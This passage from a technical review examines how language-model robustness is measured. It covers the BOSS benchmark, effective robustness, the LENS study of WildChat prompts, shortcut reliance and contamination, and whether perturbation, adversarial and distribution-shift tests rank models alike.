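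Choosing datasets by how badly a model does on them makes a benchmark harder, but it also makes the average drop a poor guide to shifts in general. BOSS has 15 shifted datasets. People or programs built four of them, including DynaSent and ANLI, to fool models, and GPT-3 wrote two more. Only the other nine consist of naturally occurring texts or ordinary questions about them.

This selection also affects the benchmark's best-known result, a comparison between small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones. The next table compares the fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model prompted with a few worked examples from the training dataset. Each shifted score is an average over the task's three datasets. Entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and question answering use F1, a score that penalises both missing and extra material.

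| Task | Fine-tuned, training population | Prompted, training population | Fine-tuned, shifted | Prompted, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic language | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on all five training populations, and the prompted model scored higher on nine of the 15 shifted datasets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better when the texts resemble the training data, and that prompting a large model is better when they do not. But they chose the shifted datasets partly because a fine-tuned model of the same type as those in the comparison failed on them. This puts the fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, as happens with fixed adversarial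 datasets to the model used in the selection. The selection probably does not explain the whole result, because T5-3B, a larger related model fine-tuned on the same reviews, scored only 51% on both DynaSent and SemEval. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is more useful as a lesson in method than as advice on which kind of model to use.

### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on shifted data mixes two qualities, how good the model is in general and how well its ability carries over to the new population. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated them by asking how a model does compared with others of the same in-distribution accuracy. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard image classifiers against each other and fitted a line through the points. If β(a) is the shifted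 accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy a, then:

**effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)**

Suppose models with 90% in-distribution accuracy usually reach 80% on the shifted set. If one of them reaches 84%, its effective robustness is +4 points. One that reaches 80% has an effective robustness of zero, even though its accuracy falls by ten points, because that drop is normal for a model with its in-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted the line relating the two accuracies after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The line becomes a curve on the original scale.

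A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both the original and shifted datasets. Suppose training against typos lowers an ordinary model's accuracy from 90% to 80% on the original data and from 80% to 74% on the shifted data. If β(80%), the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with 80% original accuracy, is 66%, effective robustness rises from zero to +8 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, which is −6 points here. They argue that a useful intervention should make both measures positive.

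The method depends on a predictable relation between accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the shifted one. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a relation in BOSS by varying model size and the amount of training. They found a straight line for sentiment classification, entity recognition and most of the toxic-language datasets. In question answering, shifted scores rose slowly at first and then steeply. In natural language inference, the relation was mostly V-shaped: as scores on the training population improved, shifted scores fell to a turning point and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn to rely on word overlap, which helps only on the training population. On AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments altered by attacks, shifted accuracy fell as accuracy on the training population rose. Fitting a single straight line to a V-shaped relation would make some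 models look robust only because of where they fall on the V.

Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the measure to more than 350 models and fitted the baseline to the fully fine-tuned ones. A prompted model can score far above this baseline for reasons that have little to do with distribution shift. In BOSS, text-davinci-003 scored 71% on MNLI and 51% on ANLI, while fine-tuned models up to the size of T5-large never exceeded about 38% on ANLI. Its effective robustness would therefore be at least 12 points. But the model had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, so its 71% is not an in-distribution accuracy in the original sense, and is low partly for that reason.

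### What LENS found in real prompts

A more direct way to tell unfamiliar texts from difficult ones is to train a second model on the target population and give both models the same test items. If the texts are difficult, both models will do poorly. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used this design on a large scale in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* and called it LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the first prompt and response from 479,000 conversations that a program classified as English.

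They divided the prompts in three ways:

- By time, they made twelve equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on the months up to some point had to answer prompts from a later month.
- By user, they formed eight groups according to how early people had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. They treated each internet address as one user.
- By place, they compared nine locations, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

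This gave 64 settings for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places, or 192 in all. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each training set contained 5,000 or 10,000 prompts with the responses OpenAI's models had given. In each setting, they compared a model trained on one population with an "oracle", the same base model trained on the target population. For the time splits, the oracle's training data covered all months up to and including the test month. Both models answered 100 prompts from the target population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

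Unlike most earlier studies, LENS also measured the size of each shift. Its main measure, MAUVE, represents each prompt as a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how often the prompts from each population fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two populations are almost the same. Random halves of the data would not score exactly 1, so Seegmiller and Preum also scored 72 randomly drawn pairs of datasets as a baseline. These pairs averaged 0.96.

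| Type of split | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the oracle (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

On average, the models trained on another population lost 73% of their head-to-head comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a 73% average loss in performance, but it does not measure a fall in accuracy. If GPT-4o slightly preferred the oracle's answer every time, the loss rate would be 100% even though the two answers were almost equally good. Leaving ties aside, two equally good models would each lose half of their comparisons. On the time splits, the older models lost 54% of the decided comparisons, only slightly more than half.

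The results for users and places are far more lopsided, with the model trained on a different group losing about 98% and 99% of the decided comparisons. Differences in the quality of the training sets can't explain this, because every pair of groups is tested in both directions. If the California data were better than the Tokyo data, the model trained on it would tend to win on prompts from both places, and wins and losses would roughly balance across the two directions. A fixed bias in GPT-4o toward the oracle's position on the page is also unlikely to explain the result, since the same judge split almost evenly on the time comparisons. The oracle's advantage must come from the match between its training prompts and the test prompts.

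It is less clear what the match consists of. User groups are slightly more alike than time periods as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate is twice as high for user groups. One reason is the overlap between training periods, which the training sets for different user groups don't have. If an older model trained on months 0 to 2 and its oracle on months 0 to 5, they share half of the oracle's period. The time results therefore don't show that the passage of time is less harmful than a change of users.

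Repeated prompts may be another reason for the oracle's advantage. The oracle never trained on the test prompts, but the procedure splits the data by prompt rather than by person, so the same person could have written prompts in both sets. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent variations of one template. Their examples of prompts by location suggest a similar pattern, as both from Pennsylvania begin "write a script about" and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. If a few heavy users supply much of a location's data, the oracle may do better because it trained on similar requests from them, not because people in Massachusetts write differently from people in Paris. Testing each oracle on people absent from its training data would show how much of its advantage remains. The language filter also missed some prompts, since at least one example from Paris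 is in French.

Within each type of split, larger shifts tended to come with larger losses. Older models did worse as the gap between training and test months grew. The Tokyo and California populations were relatively similar (MAUVE 0.54), and the model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons in California, compared with an average of 88% across splits by place. The results apply to small models that learned to follow instructions from a narrow set of users, and they matter most to a company that fine-tunes a model on its current customers' requests. A general chat model trained on prompts from all these groups would not face the same shift.

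### Do shifted datasets still test anything?

Some well-known shifted datasets are no longer difficult tests of robustness. Gupta and colleagues searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for pairs of training and test datasets used to study robustness. They found 101 pairs based on 13 common training datasets, and fine-tuned 19 models ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. On 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted test. Gupta and colleagues conclude that further research on these pairs is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

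Under this rule, one successful model out of 19 is enough to retire a dataset. The other models may still fail, which matters to a developer who uses one of them. But the success of even a small model shows that ordinary fine-tuning can handle the shift, so a new method's success on it is weak evidence of progress. Some of the remaining pairs are also poor tests. Their drop is small only because the models score poorly on both datasets, and a gap might appear as in-distribution accuracy improves.

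Difficulty varied greatly by task. Almost all the pairs for checking claims and recognising paraphrases still caused large drops. No model for answering questions about a passage both reached an F1 of 90% and kept a similar score under shift. Scores varied just as much across challenge sets. The best suitable model scored 94.5% on a set of film reviews rewritten to reverse their opinion, but only 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, whose paired questions share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

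A difficult dataset can also fail to reveal the weakness the tester is looking for. Researchers often assume that a model with high accuracy on shifted data can't be relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They ranked five popular models trained on SQuAD, along with others they trained themselves, in two ways.

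One ranking used accuracy on each of several other question-answering datasets. The other used reliance on five shortcuts, such as choosing the phrase closest to words from the question. To measure reliance, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't, then computed the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that gets 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second has a reliance of 10%.

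They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement that Lunardi and colleagues used in their paraphrase study. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + tau) / 2 of the model pairs in the same order. A tau of 0 therefore means that the rankings agree on half of the pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Tau with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order (%) | Shortcut reliance of a model trained on it (%) |
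|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90.5 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88.0 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 87.5 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85.0 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 54.5 | 3.2 |

Accuracy on Natural Questions gives almost no information about which models avoid the shortcuts, and much less than accuracy on SQuAD, the in-distribution test. TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD is less certain. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the difference between SQuAD's tau of 0.70 and TriviaQA's 0.81 would come from only two or three pairs, while the difference between SQuAD and Natural Questions would come from about 14. Štefánik and colleagues give a slightly higher tau for TriviaQA, 0.87, elsewhere in the paper, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. SQuAD may have an unfair advantage, because the shortcut measure uses the same validation questions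 as the in-distribution test.

The last column may partly explain the weak results. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the other datasets, the models relied on the same kinds of shortcut, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. If a shortcut works in both populations, relying on it can raise accuracy on the shifted dataset too. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA still ranks models well even though training on it leads to heavy reliance on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of SearchQA and Natural Questions also contributes, since their passages contain separators or references that SQuAD lacks.

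A score on Natural Questions is still good evidence of how well a model answers questions that people might want to ask it, but it doesn't reliably show how much the model relies on shortcuts. A developer who picked the top model on Natural Questions or NewsQA could end up with one whose average reliance on shortcuts was 23% higher.

### When nobody knows what the model has read

All the tests described so far require knowing the training population, which outsiders often can't establish for a general-purpose model. Yuan and colleagues note that the shifted datasets in BOSS may not be new to large models, and that memorised items could inflate the models' scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) argues that even very large models are still limited by their training data, so shift remains a problem, but it has become harder to tell which data falls outside the training population.

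Yuan and colleagues regard time as the only confirmed distribution shift for such models, because text that appeared after a model's training data were collected can't be in that data. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) follows this approach by comparing questions from 2023 with questions from 6 August to 31 December 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. It records accuracy and how often the models decline to answer.

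Recent questions are certain to be new to a model, but some test only whether it admits ignorance. For example, it can't work out who won an election held after its training ended. Questions like "Who is the prime minister?" involve a concept shift, since the wording stays the same while the correct answer changes. A recent film review avoids this problem because the model can judge its sentiment from the text alone. However, a new review may closely resemble millions of old ones, so the fact that the model hasn't seen it doesn't guarantee that it comes from a different population.

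A cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small one on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain no typos, so misspelled stories are out of distribution, and the experimenter can vary the size of the shift by changing the share of misspelled words. The model processes individual characters, so a typo can't change how the text splits into tokens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) also trains models from scratch, to study whether step-by-step reasoning extends beyond the training data. Researchers know what these models were trained on, but the results may not carry over to models trained on much of the web.

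Testers can also try to estimate how much the test data overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, compares the content of its test images with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of those models have an overlap of 5% or less. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, so the paper's argument about them starts from this finding. That is reasonable only if closed models were trained on similar data.

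LENS avoids much of the difficulty by defining the shift relative to the fine-tuning data, which the experimenters chose. All the models in a comparison share the same pre-training, so it can't explain why one does better than another. The comparison shows only the effect of changing the last stage of training, and doesn't show whether the prompts were new to the base model.

The test population can be as poorly defined as the training population. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that an ordinary average gives every item equal weight, as if the benchmark were a random sample of the prompts that matter to its users. Suppose seven of a benchmark's twelve items are about mathematics. Model A gets all seven right but only one of the other five, while model B gets three of the seven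 and four of the five. Model A scores higher, with eight correct answers to B's seven. But for a user whose prompts are 10% mathematics, the expected accuracies are 28% for A and 76% for B.

Ailem and colleagues reweighted the items in four real benchmarks, using groups of items on which models tended to succeed or fail together. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in rankings of as many as 14 models. Calling one benchmark "in-distribution" and another "shifted" therefore gives little information unless the tester specifies which population each is meant to represent.

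### Allowing for differences that the tester can't observe

In practice, a developer often has plenty of texts from the new population but no correct answers for them. A common way to estimate accuracy there is to reweight the items that do have answers. Suppose 80% of a website's reviews are short and 20% are long, and a classifier gets 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones wrong. Its error rate is 14%. On a new forum, 30% of the reviews are short and 70% are long. Each short review then gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and each long one a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so:

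estimated error on the forum = 0.8 × 0.375 × 10% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 30% = 24%

This estimate is correct only if reviews of similar length are equally difficult on the forum and the website. If people on the forum are more sarcastic, the true error could be well above 24%. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) call such a factor an omitted variable in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. An omitted variable may lie outside the text, like the writer's age or intentions, or be present in the text but missing from the numerical features that represent the text. Weighting based on those features cannot correct for it.

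Lin and colleagues bound the harm that such variables can do. The bound below applies to a model's loss, and the error rate can serve as one:

**worst-case loss = reweighted estimate + S × σ × ν**

Two of the quantities, σ and ν, can be computed from the available data. σ is the typical size of the error in predicting the model's loss from the observed features, and ν is the root mean square of the weights, which grows as the populations diverge. S, the strength of the omitted variables, is the product of three terms: how much of the unexplained variation in the loss these variables account for, how much they would change the weights, and how closely these two effects coincide. If sarcasm is no more common on the forum than on the website, or if it causes no errors, S is zero and the ordinary estimate is right.

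In the example, σ is about 0.34 and ν about 1.60, so their product is 0.54. With S = 0.1, the worst-case error is 24% + 5.4 points, or about 29%. With S = 0.3, it is about 40%.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4.1, using MATH, a set of competition problems, as the source and MATH-Perturb as the target. MATH-Perturb consists of edited versions of the same kind of problem, so this is closer to a perturbation test than to a natural shift. One version makes surface changes, such as new numbers, and the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. The standard adjustment was too optimistic for both, particularly the second. Lin and colleagues then raised S until the bound matched the model's true performance, and S had to be much larger when the reasoning had changed. This fits the idea that the features captured changes in numbers better than changes in reasoning.

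That procedure requires correct answers from the target population, and a tester who has them can measure accuracy directly. Without them, the tester has to assume a value for S. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible value by hiding some known features and seeing how much they would have mattered. The right value can vary widely between shifts. When Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, the benefit peaked at an S of about 0.06 for a shift between two social media sites, and at about 0.8 for a shift in the emotional tone that writers intended. In the forum example, the first value would give a worst-case error of 27% and the second 67%. A bound that loose reflects the uncertainty but gives little help in deciding whether to deploy the model.

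The method also assumes that any text that could appear in the new population could appear in the old one. Otherwise the weight would require division by zero. If a forum's users write in a language that never appears on the website, reweighting the website's reviews cannot estimate how the classifier will handle their posts.

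## Do the three kinds of test agree about which models are robust?

Few studies have compared perturbation suites, adversarial attacks and shifted datasets by giving the same models more than one kind of test, and most of the language studies are small. If all three measured one underlying quality, they would rank models in much the same order, and a tester would need only one of them. Kumar and Mishra doubt that there is such a quality, and describe robustness in large language models as a collection of related abilities that may conflict with each other.

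### Four tests, four verdicts

Gupta and colleagues used the widest range of tests on fine-tuned models. They included CheckList and contrast sets as well as the attacks and shifted datasets described earlier.

The CheckList experiment used 19 models fine-tuned on QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions are duplicates. All 19 scored above 89% on the ordinary test items. Their scores varied much more on 53 CheckList tests for the same task, and the lowest, from a small model called OPT-125M, was 51%, about what random guessing would achieve. Every model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests, and on seven tests no model scored above 60%. Those seven are harder to interpret than the rest, because the models may all share the same weaknesses, or the tests' expected answers may not match how QQP's annotators labelled duplicates.

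Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several individual tests, moving up one size lowered accuracy by 10%. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, once fine-tuned, did no better than the 11-billion-parameter version of T5.

For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues prompted a single model, Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Its consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original items in the same sets. Part of that gap is unavoidable because consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy, so the comparison with 2020, when the first contrast sets appeared, is more informative. Consistency had risen a lot on four datasets, including IMDB film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, two question-answering datasets, accuracy had improved without a matching gain in consistency. Asking the model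 to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset.

| Test | Models and tasks | Verdict on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted datasets | 19 fine-tuned models, several tasks | Some well-known shifts no longer cause trouble |
| CheckList | 19 fine-tuned models, duplicate questions and SQuAD | Accurate models still lack basic skills |
| Contrast sets | Flan-T5-11B, prompted | Better than in 2020 on some datasets, still low on most |
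| Attacks | 19 fine-tuned models, MNLI and AG News | Earlier success rates exaggerated the weakness |

The differences between these verdicts don't show that the tests disagree about which models are robust. The four experiments use different tasks, and one uses a single model, so nobody can calculate from them whether the models that do best on one test also do best on another. The last verdict is mostly about the quality of the attacks. Also, of the several kinds of test in CheckList, only the invariance tests are perturbation tests in this report's sense.

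The results allow a rough comparison by task. Duplicate-question models did badly on both CheckList and PAWS-QQP, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words. Sentiment classifiers did well on both shifted data and contrast sets, and the best one labelled 95.7% of the rewritten IMDB reviews correctly. However, the sentiment classifier that Yuan and colleagues tested got about half the items wrong on two datasets they had chosen partly for their difficulty, so whether sentiment classification looks nearly solved depends on who picks the datasets.

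Whether adversarial attacks or distribution shift lowers scores more also depends on the task. In question answering, the best score on Adversarial SQuAD was 84.1, about 10 points below the same model's ordinary score. The best score on NewsQA, which uses news articles, was 66.6, or 25 points below, though some of that loss may come from different labelling rules rather than fragility. In natural language inference, by contrast, models trained on MNLI did well on new genres of text but far worse on ANLI's human-written attacks.

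### General-purpose models

Meta made a similar comparison for the versions of Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It paired ordinary benchmarks with ones it called adversarial: SQuAD, for question answering, with Adversarial SQuAD and a similar set; GSM8K, for school mathematics, with GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K's problems; and QQP, for paraphrase detection, with PAWS. The models scored about as well on the adversarial set as on the ordinary one in paraphrase detection, but substantially lower in question answering and mathematics.

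The result for paraphrases contrasts with the poor scores of fine-tuned models on PAWS-QQP. Fine-tuning on QQP may teach a model that questions with shared words are usually duplicates, and PAWS includes pairs that share words but aren't duplicates. A prompted model that never trained on QQP alone is less likely to learn this shortcut. However, equal scores show only that the model does no worse on the harder set, and the scores could both be mediocre.

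Memorised questions are an obvious suspect for the gap in mathematics, but Meta estimated that overlap with the training data had raised its GSM8K scores by 1.3 points at most. (The estimate relies on matching short runs of words, so it could miss reworded copies.)

Meta also changed the order and labels of multiple-choice answers and the format of the prompt. This barely affected the performance of its models, especially the largest. Llama 3 therefore looks robust to these perturbations but not in the question-answering results, although the two kinds of test also use different tasks. These results are weak evidence about attacks, because none of the adversarial sets was made by searching for inputs that cause Llama 3 to fail.

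Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) directly measured the correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from Mistral. The adversarial benchmarks were PromptRobust, which alters the instruction in the prompt, and AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE. For distribution shift, they used product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart and a set of medical cases called DDXPlus, assuming that both were new to the models.

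Yang and colleagues then tried two methods meant to make a model more robust. In one, the model checks its input for suspicious words and repairs them before answering, and in the other, it rewrites the input to resemble a few examples. This gave each model three or four scores per benchmark, one without treatment and one for each treatment. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, plotted the adversarial scores against the distribution-shift scores, and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the correlation. The slope was near zero for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral.

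This is weak evidence, mainly because there are so few scores. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured three times each, their correlation will be above 0.5 or below -0.5 two-thirds of the time. Pooling several pairs of benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the pairs reuse the same scores. The negative slope for Llama 2 13B comes largely from one treatment, the repair method, which lowered accuracy on PromptRobust from 77.4% to 58.3% and raised it on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues warn that a single benchmark strongly affected this result.

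One of the scores also looks like a misprint. Llama 2 7B with rewriting has a reported accuracy of 60% and recall of 16% on DDXPlus, but accuracy and recall are equal in every other entry for that dataset. If the accuracy was really 16%, the untreated model's rescaled score should be 0.82 instead of 0.16.

There is a more basic problem. A slope across treatments of one model indicates whether a method that helps on one test also helps on the other. It can't show whether the two tests rank different models in the same order. The untreated scores are more useful for that:

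| Model | PromptRobust (%) | AdvGLUE++ (%) | Flipkart (%) | DDXPlus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |

On three of the benchmarks, Mixtral comes first and Llama 2 7B last. On AdvGLUE++, the top two are 0.4 points apart, too close to rank. The adversarial and shifted tests give almost the same order for these models. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, so the agreement could be luck. Mixtral may also come first only because it is the most capable of the three and does better on nearly any test.

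### Taking general ability out of the comparison

Tests can agree because they all reward general ability, even if they share nothing else. Suppose that a tester gives four sentiment classifiers a typo test and a set of forum posts. An ordinary classifier with a clean accuracy of 70% scores 60% on the typo test and 50% on the forum, while one with a clean accuracy of 90% scores 84% and 80%. Each of the four models differs from these expected values by 2 points:

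| Model | Clean (%) | Typos (%) | Forum (%) | Typos, against expected | Forum, against expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 70 | 58 | 48 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 90 | 86 | 78 | +2 | −2 |
| D | 90 | 82 | 82 | −2 | +2 |

The correlation between the two accuracies is 0.98, because C and D beat A and B on everything. The correlation is 0.66 for drops from clean accuracy and exactly zero for effective robustness, shown in the last two columns. All three figures correctly describe the same four models. Both tests favor D over A, but they rank C and D in opposite orders.

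### Larger samples from image classification

The best evidence on this question comes from image classifiers. Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them under 213 conditions. In some, the synthetic conditions, a program blurred the pictures, added noise or simulated fog, or an adversarial attack made tiny changes to the pixels. Others, the natural conditions, used unaltered photographs from a different source. One natural set, ImageNetV2, contains new pictures collected by the same procedure as the standard test set, ImageNet.

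Among models with special training or extra data, they found a correlation of 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 after allowing for ordinary accuracy, meaning that one score accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The comparison leaves out ordinary models because they have little robustness beyond what their accuracy predicts. Neither synthetic test was much use for predicting which of the remaining models would do unusually well on new photographs.

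The link isn't weak for every natural shift. Two tests score a model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to a person. Models trained to withstand attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one and 4.9 on the other. That makes sense, because choosing the worst frame from a small group is much like choosing the worst edit in an attack. But the training lowered general accuracy so much that, for one common design, these models did worse on the video frames than models without it, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. On a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the usual objects, one attack-trained model had positive effective robustness and also did better than the model without that training.

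Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that the choice of corruptions is partly to blame. They took 40 corruptions and measured, for each pair, how much training a model on one also protects it against the other. They used these measurements to sort the corruptions into six groups, most of them intuitive, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour changes. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

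They then built thousands of small suites and compared each with five natural datasets. Suites of six corruptions predicted natural robustness better when the corruptions came from six groups (average correlation 0.716) than from two (0.668). Suites that drew unevenly from the groups did worse. The best design, with three corruptions from every group, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two established suites. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison between suites is somewhat more precise because they all use the same models, but the advantage over the better of the two established suites is still small.

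The more striking difference is between the two papers' results on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues found that the established suites had correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 with natural robustness, higher than the balanced suites, while Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions. The papers use different models and corruptions, and they also define robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues use the raw drop in accuracy, which gave 0.66 in the example above even though effective robustness gave zero. They say that their models have comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a small network to a very large one trained on far more data, so differences in general ability probably remain. This problem affects their comparison of suites less than the correlations themselves, since they tested every suite on the same models.

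It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text. Comparisons of language models surely also need to allow for ordinary accuracy, but this is harder to do. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, whereas Yuan and colleagues found a V-shaped relation for natural language inference, which leaves no simple baseline to subtract. Balancing the test suite also seems sound in principle for text. A suite with ten kinds of typo and one paraphrase mostly measures robustness to typos. A tester could find which edits belong together by training a model on each edit and testing it on the others.

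The correlations found for images may not hold for text, because scores on edited text also depend on whether the edits preserved the correct answer. Text may still behave similarly. Belinkov and Bisk, cited by Taori and colleagues, compared artificial and naturally occurring changes to single words and found that language models' robustness to one transferred only partly to the other.

### Why the relation can change direction

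Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training against attacks can either help or hurt a model under distribution shift, depending on the data. Such training might help by discouraging the model from relying on fragile details. Earlier theoretical work had described a trade-off, in which it makes a model rely more on shortcuts.

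The setup has two classes and two features. The core feature always matches the correct label. The spurious feature matches it in a fraction ζ of the training data but only half of the test data, so it is useless for predicting test labels. Each feature also has a separability, which is the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each class. More separable features are easier to learn.

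The analysis fits a linear classifier to clean data, then moves every training example a small distance in the direction that most worsens its performance. It then trains a second classifier on the altered examples. If the second classifier does better than the first on the test data, the perturbations have improved robustness to shift.

A rough calculation shows why the outcome varies. Suppose the features are the warmth of a review's wording (core) and how much it mentions a popular director (spurious). In positive reviews, the core feature averages μ₁, and in negative ones −μ₁. The spurious feature averages μ₂ in the direction of the label for a share ζ of reviews and μ₂ in the opposite direction for the rest, so its average signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. The perturbation pushes both features by ε against the label:

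core signal: μ₁ → μ₁ − ε

spurious signal: (2ζ − 1)μ₂ → (2ζ − 1)μ₂ − ε

Both lose the same amount, so the weaker signal loses the larger share. With ε = 0.1:

| μ₁ | μ₂ | ζ | Core signal | Spurious signal | Robustness to shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 → 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 → 1.7 (−6%) | Falls |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 → 0.9 (−10%) | 0.4 → 0.3 (−25%) | Rises |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 → 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 → 0.8 (−11%) | Rises |

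In the first row, the director is an easy and reliable clue in the training data, and the perturbation makes it look even better by comparison. In the second row, the clue is less reliable, and in the third it is harder to learn than the wording. In both of these rows, the second classifier relies more on the core feature. This calculation uses only averages, but the full derivation for the best possible linear classifier gives the same pattern.

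The gains also depend on the type of perturbation. They appear when the perturbation moves every feature by the same amount, but Wang and colleagues found no dependable gain when it moves each feature in proportion to how much the classifier relies on that feature.

Their experiments used artificial data with two numbers per example. Ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, produced the same pattern as the two-stage version. They didn't test text, and they note that separability is difficult to measure in real data, so a developer can't yet use the result to predict what will happen to a given language model. But the result gives reason to doubt that any one correlation between adversarial and shifted scores holds for every dataset. If the same training can help on one dataset and harm on another, models given different amounts of it could show a positive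 correlation on the first and a negative one on the second.

### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run a perturbation suite, an attack and a test of natural shift on the same large set of language models. The closest is *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models. One group of tests measures adversarial robustness with AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Another measures out-of-distribution robustness with sentiment-analysis texts rewritten in other styles.

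Even a strong correlation between those two scores would not show whether the three kinds of test agree. The first group uses fixed adversarial sets, not a fresh attack on each model. The rewritten texts are edited copies of existing items, so in this report's terms they are closer to a perturbation suite than to a natural shift. Fixed sets can also give newer models a large advantage. Taori and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a language test whose designers removed items that existing models found easy. The best model scored 59% when SWAG was released, and BERT scored 86% two months later, slightly above a human expert.

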